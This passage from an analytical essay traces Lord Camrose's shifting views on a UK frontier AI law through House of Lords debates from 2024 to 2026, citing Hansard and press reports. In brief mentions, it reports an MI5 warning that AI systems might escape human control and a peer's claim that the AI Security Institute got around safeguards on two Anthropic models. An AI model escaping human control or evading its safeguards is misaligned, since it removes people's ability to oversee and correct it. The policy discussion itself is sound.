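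His worry about access has some basis. Lord Hannan told peers in October 2024 that his new iPhone had an AI feature that Apple had left off iPhones sold in the EU. Apple added it there the following spring. Delays could hurt the AI Security Institute more than customers, since it needs to see models before they go on sale. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials feared the institute might lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created.

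That access had already come under threat in 2026, however, even though Britain had no frontier AI law. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release, and reversed the request only in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan's statement of 12 October describes weeks of work with the companies and the US government to keep the access. But a British law could not have overruled Washington, and could only have made a company choose between following the American government's request and keeping its British customers.

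Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A rule about sales applies wherever a company builds its models, which counters both the claim that no single country could pass such a law and Camrose's point of October 2024 about developers moving their work abroad. But a company might still decide, as Reynolds feared, not to sell in Britain, which is a much smaller market than the EU and has less bargaining power.

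## Did Camrose want the bill, or only to know what was coming?

In these exchanges, Camrose asked Labour ministers what the law on frontier AI would contain and when it would arrive, but he never told them that Britain should pass one. He had put off such a law himself as a minister, so Labour could fairly have accused him of complaining about a delay he had started.

### Why he did not legislate as minister

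In the spring of 2024 Lord Holmes took a private member's bill on AI through the Lords. Such bills come from members who are not ministers, and few become law. This one would have created an AI authority to look for gaps between existing regulators. It would also have required companies that used AI to have a responsible officer, and products that relied on AI to carry labels. Many of its principles came from the Conservatives' own White Paper. According to Hansard, Holmes told peers on 22 March that if ministers thought the principles good enough to publish, they should put them into law. He also asked what anyone would know in 12 months that they did not know already.

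Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2024) records Camrose's reply for the government. He said existing regulators could act on AI at once, while a law made too soon could miss the real risks, burden harmless uses or go out of date. He thought it was too early to require responsible officers, even at the companies with the most capable systems. He also said nobody had yet shown that labelling technology worked at scale.

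He treated frontier models separately, saying that their developers might need "additional binding measures" and that every country would have to legislate once it understood the risks better. The government was discussing such measures with experts and planned to publish the findings later that year. In a written answer on 1 May, recorded in Hansard, he repeated that all countries would eventually need to legislate, but said that the government would not "rush to regulate" before it had a mature understanding of the risks. His objection to a frontier law was therefore about timing, and he had already accepted the eventual need for one when Labour promised it that summer.

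Holmes's bill passed its last stage in the Lords on 10 May, eight weeks before the election. Lord Leong, speaking for Labour's front bench, welcomed its principles and said that a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation". Camrose said that the government had not ruled out a new law but still preferred to do without one for now. Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, thought that ministers were losing the lead Sunak had taken on AI safety. He said that if there was to be no legislative framework, "we need to know that". Camrose replied, according to Hansard, that there was "a real advantage to waiting for the right moment". Nine months later, Camrose made much the same complaint to Vallance as Empey had made to him.

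### What he wanted in opposition

Camrose explained his view of regulation most fully on 21 November 2024, in a Lords debate on a committee report about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) contains the whole speech. He wanted rules to state principles where possible, because detailed regulation of a technology "relies fatally on necessarily rigid definitions of highly dynamic concepts". He thought existing regulators should handle most AI regulation, because each sector uses AI differently, with central staff to watch for new risks and co-ordinate. He would have been happy for a single AI regulator to do those central tasks, but did not think it "mission critical at this stage". He asked whether Labour still broadly agreed with this approach and, if not, where it differed.

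His argument about definitions applies to the AI bill, though he did not mention the bill in the speech. A law on the most powerful models has to define them, perhaps by the computing power used to train them, and developers may soon find ways to get the same abilities with less.

He also warned that a copyright rule for AI would be "not very far from pointless" if it ignored offshoring, because a laboratory could copy the same works in a country with looser rules. He had raised the same problem a month earlier about rules on AI development in general. He knew of one possible answer, which he attributed to the EU. A country can ban the use of AI tools whose developers infringed copyright in training them, wherever the training took place. He doubted this would work without an international technical standard for marking who owns a work and on what terms others may use it.

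Lord Black of Brentwood, a Conservative and deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group, later gave peers a counterexample. In June 2026 Google announced that it would give publishers around the world more control over the use of their work, after the UK's competition regulator set binding requirements for its search business. Black argued that big technology companies would not flee from proportionate rules (Hansard, 2026). This is only one case, and it concerns a service that Google offers in Britain, so it is weak evidence about where companies would choose to train their models. But it suggests that a rule tied to the British market can change what a company does elsewhere.

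### Was he inconsistent?

It is easy to accuse Camrose of inconsistency. In May 2024 he praised waiting, and in June 2025 he found it "very disappointing" that the bill would be a year late. Vallance used an argument very close to Camrose's own when he warned that the government would get a rushed consultation wrong. Camrose had also left companies uncertain. His government expected to place a duty on regulators and thought that binding measures for frontier developers might follow, but it set no date for either. Readers of his written answer of 1 May 2024 would have learned little more than that a law was coming eventually.

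In Camrose's defence, a law that may come one day is different from one that a government has promised to bring in urgently. An announced but undefined law can burden companies more than either a clear law or none. A company can work out the cost of complying with a law already in force, and with no law it need not spend anything. But if ministers announce a law without describing it, the company may prepare for rules that never arrive, or hold back a project until it knows more. Camrose had at least told companies to expect no law for the time being. He had also set dates for some of the work that would come first. He asked regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024, which they did, and promised the findings on frontier models that year, though he lost office before they were due. Labour never set a firm date for its consultation.

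This defence fits most of what he asked. In February and April 2025 he asked about the bill's scope, timing and purpose, but did not ask Vallance to hurry. His disappointment in June 2025 fits less well, since it suggests that he wanted the bill sooner, but he mentioned it only in passing in a speech about the data bill. The defence does not excuse his earlier reply to Empey, which failed to give the clarity that Empey had asked for and that Camrose himself later demanded. Camrose also had a political reason to keep his questions neutral, since an opposition spokesman can embarrass ministers over a broken promise without saying whether he would have kept it.

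### Did the uncertainty do harm?

Camrose said in February 2025 that the uncertainty was hurting AI laboratories, their customers and others, but he offered no evidence, such as a figure or the name of a company that had postponed an investment. He had, however, given examples when he criticised the EU's AI Act.

Other peers also made this argument without evidence. On 8 January 2026 Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, said that companies had to prepare for potentially heavy-handed measures while being "left in a state of flux". But according to Hansard (2026), he also said that only the United States and China were ahead of the UK in total AI investment. Investment might have been higher under a clear policy, but nobody in the debate tried to show this. Later that month Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, suggested to Lloyd that the absence of tighter regulation can impede innovation when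 people confidently expect it.

The harm probably depended on how broad the bill would be. Labour's original version would have bound a handful of companies, most of them American and able to pay for lawyers. A British hospital or start-up that used their models would have had little to prepare for, but it had more reason to worry if the bill might expand to cover copyright or facial recognition. Camrose's questions about scope were therefore more useful to most businesses than his questions about dates.

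Ministers defended the delay by saying that haste would make bad law. Hansard's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026) records the government saying in February 2026 that it would legislate where necessary, "but we will do so carefully". Leong, who had promised urgency in 2024, was by then a government whip and sometimes answered for ministers. On 8 January he told peers that a single AI bill covering everything would be very difficult "because we may miss something".

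That is a reasonable objection to the broad law Holmes wanted, but it does not apply to the bill Labour had promised, which was never meant to cover everything. The need for care also does not explain why ministers told Camrose so little. They could have published a consultation paper describing the options and still taken their time over the bill. The Conservatives had published a White Paper and a response to the consultation on it without committing to a law.

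### The peers who wanted a law

Holmes and Lord Clement-Jones, by contrast, asked for legislation outright. On 4 June 2026 Holmes opened a debate on whether there was a case for a cross-sector AI bill, and said there was. He still wanted statutory principles, responsible officers in companies and labelling.

Clement-Jones had called in January for binding legislation "with clear mandates, not advisory powers", and asked Leong whether regulating AI only where people use it gave developers "a free pass". Leong answered that AI had several layers, from infrastructure to models, and that ministers were still finding out which to regulate. In the June debate, Clement-Jones described the frontier law as "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". He cited a finding by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, that 89% of the public supported an independent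 AI regulator with enforcement powers.

In opposition, Camrose shared their complaint about uncertainty but did not call for a law. Holmes had argued in May 2024, in the debate that Camrose answered as minister, that Parliament should legislate because consumers and businesses craved "clarity and certainty".

His party had no single view either. In the June debate Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, supported a short law requiring regulators to adopt the White Paper's principles, which was close to what Camrose had expected to introduce. Lord Young of Acton strongly opposed more regulation of a growing industry. Camrose, who had lost his hereditary seat in April, did not speak. Lord Markham closed for the Conservatives, cited Camrose's case for a period without statutory rules, and said he did not know what Labour's approach was.

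Harper then asked Lloyd why the government had changed its mind. She said that AI had many uses and that regulators understood their own sectors. Labour had thought the same in 2024, when it was still promising a frontier law, so her answer does not explain why the party dropped the promise.

### Did his view change in 2026?

By January 2026 Camrose sounded more worried. On 8 January peers debated a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that AI systems might escape human control. Camrose told them that when he took his first university course on AI, in 1999, artificial general intelligence was closer to a thought experiment than a serious possibility, and that the technology was now moving faster than anyone had expected. According to Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), he thought that keeping frontier AI safe required an internationally accepted definition of artificial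 general intelligence, better co-ordination between countries, and "alignment" with human goals, though he said that nobody knew what alignment meant in practice or how to turn it into rules.

His call for a definition is hard to reconcile with his speech of November 2024, in which rigid definitions were his main objection to detailed rules. When he asked for the definition, he said regulation would "always lag behind capability" without a common one, so he did not seem to want it only for negotiations, where governments may need an agreed term even if they never write it into law. Leong did not offer a definition. He listed Britain's work at the G7, the OECD and the United Nations, and said he hoped this would reassure Camrose.

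On 26 January, Camrose told Lloyd that rules on developing superintelligent AI would have to be global, because companies can do the research almost anywhere. He asked whether Britain was making full use of its ability to bring countries together, and whether political uncertainty at home might weaken it. Lloyd called this "an extremely important point", according to Parallel Parliament. She cited trade deals and Britain's role in an international network on testing AI, but did not say how countries might agree on binding rules and did not respond to the remark about politics.

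Three days later Baroness Neville-Jones, another Conservative, described the main obstacle to global rules: the United States would not regulate AI development while Donald Trump was president and would probably stand in the way of others, so Britain had to act for itself (Hansard, 2026). Lord Hunt was more hopeful about global rules, since countries had agreed arms treaties during the Cold War. American policy did shift a little, and by June Trump had set up a framework for federal officials to vet powerful models before release. But if Neville-Jones was broadly right, waiting for global rules could mean having no rules for years, and Camrose did not say what Britain should do in the meantime.

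His view of a British frontier law had therefore changed less than his tone. In 2024 he thought every country would need to legislate in time, and in 2026 he said that "national approaches alone will not work", which does not rule out national laws. He had once held that legislation should wait for a mature understanding of the risks. He did not say that such an understanding had been reached, and his remarks on alignment suggest he thought it was still some way off.

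He kept asking for clarity after he returned to the Lords that June. According to UK Parliament, he asked on 16 June what the government meant by "sovereign AI", a term for AI capability under national control. In the same exchange, another peer asked for legislation on the AI Security Institute. According to Hansard, the peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards on two of Anthropic's models and that the company had released the models anyway.

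By 16 July, when the Lords held a question time on AI legislation, ministers had largely returned to the policy Camrose had defended in office, which relied mostly on existing regulators and included no frontier law. Camrose said that the Conservatives understood the policy, but that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add greatly to the regulators' work. He asked whether ministers planned to add more, whether regulators would have the skills and resources they needed, and whether the new prime minister supported the approach. He did not ask what had become of the AI bill. The minister answered only the question about skills and resources. According to Hansard, she said that regulators would be able to recover more of their costs through fees and would get technical advice from the National Cyber Security Centre.

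On 21 July Clement-Jones asked an urgent question about the abolition of DSIT. Camrose welcomed the presence of an AI minister at cabinet but thought the change removed "a good deal of clarity". He asked who was now responsible for AI policy: the new business department, the Cabinet Office or the minister himself. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported that day that AI policy was moving to the Cabinet Office. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, who answered for the government, told peers that the AI Security Institute would go to the centre of government and the Sovereign AI Unit to the business department. Dom Hallas, who runs the lobby group Startup Coalition, also raised a concern, asking in City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* whether dividing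 responsibility between three departments would make it harder to get things done.

Camrose was just as wary of loosely defined powers when a real bill was in front of him. On 1 September, as peers began detailed work on the cyber bill, he told the minister that it had "rather too many" provisions that seemed to be there "just in case".
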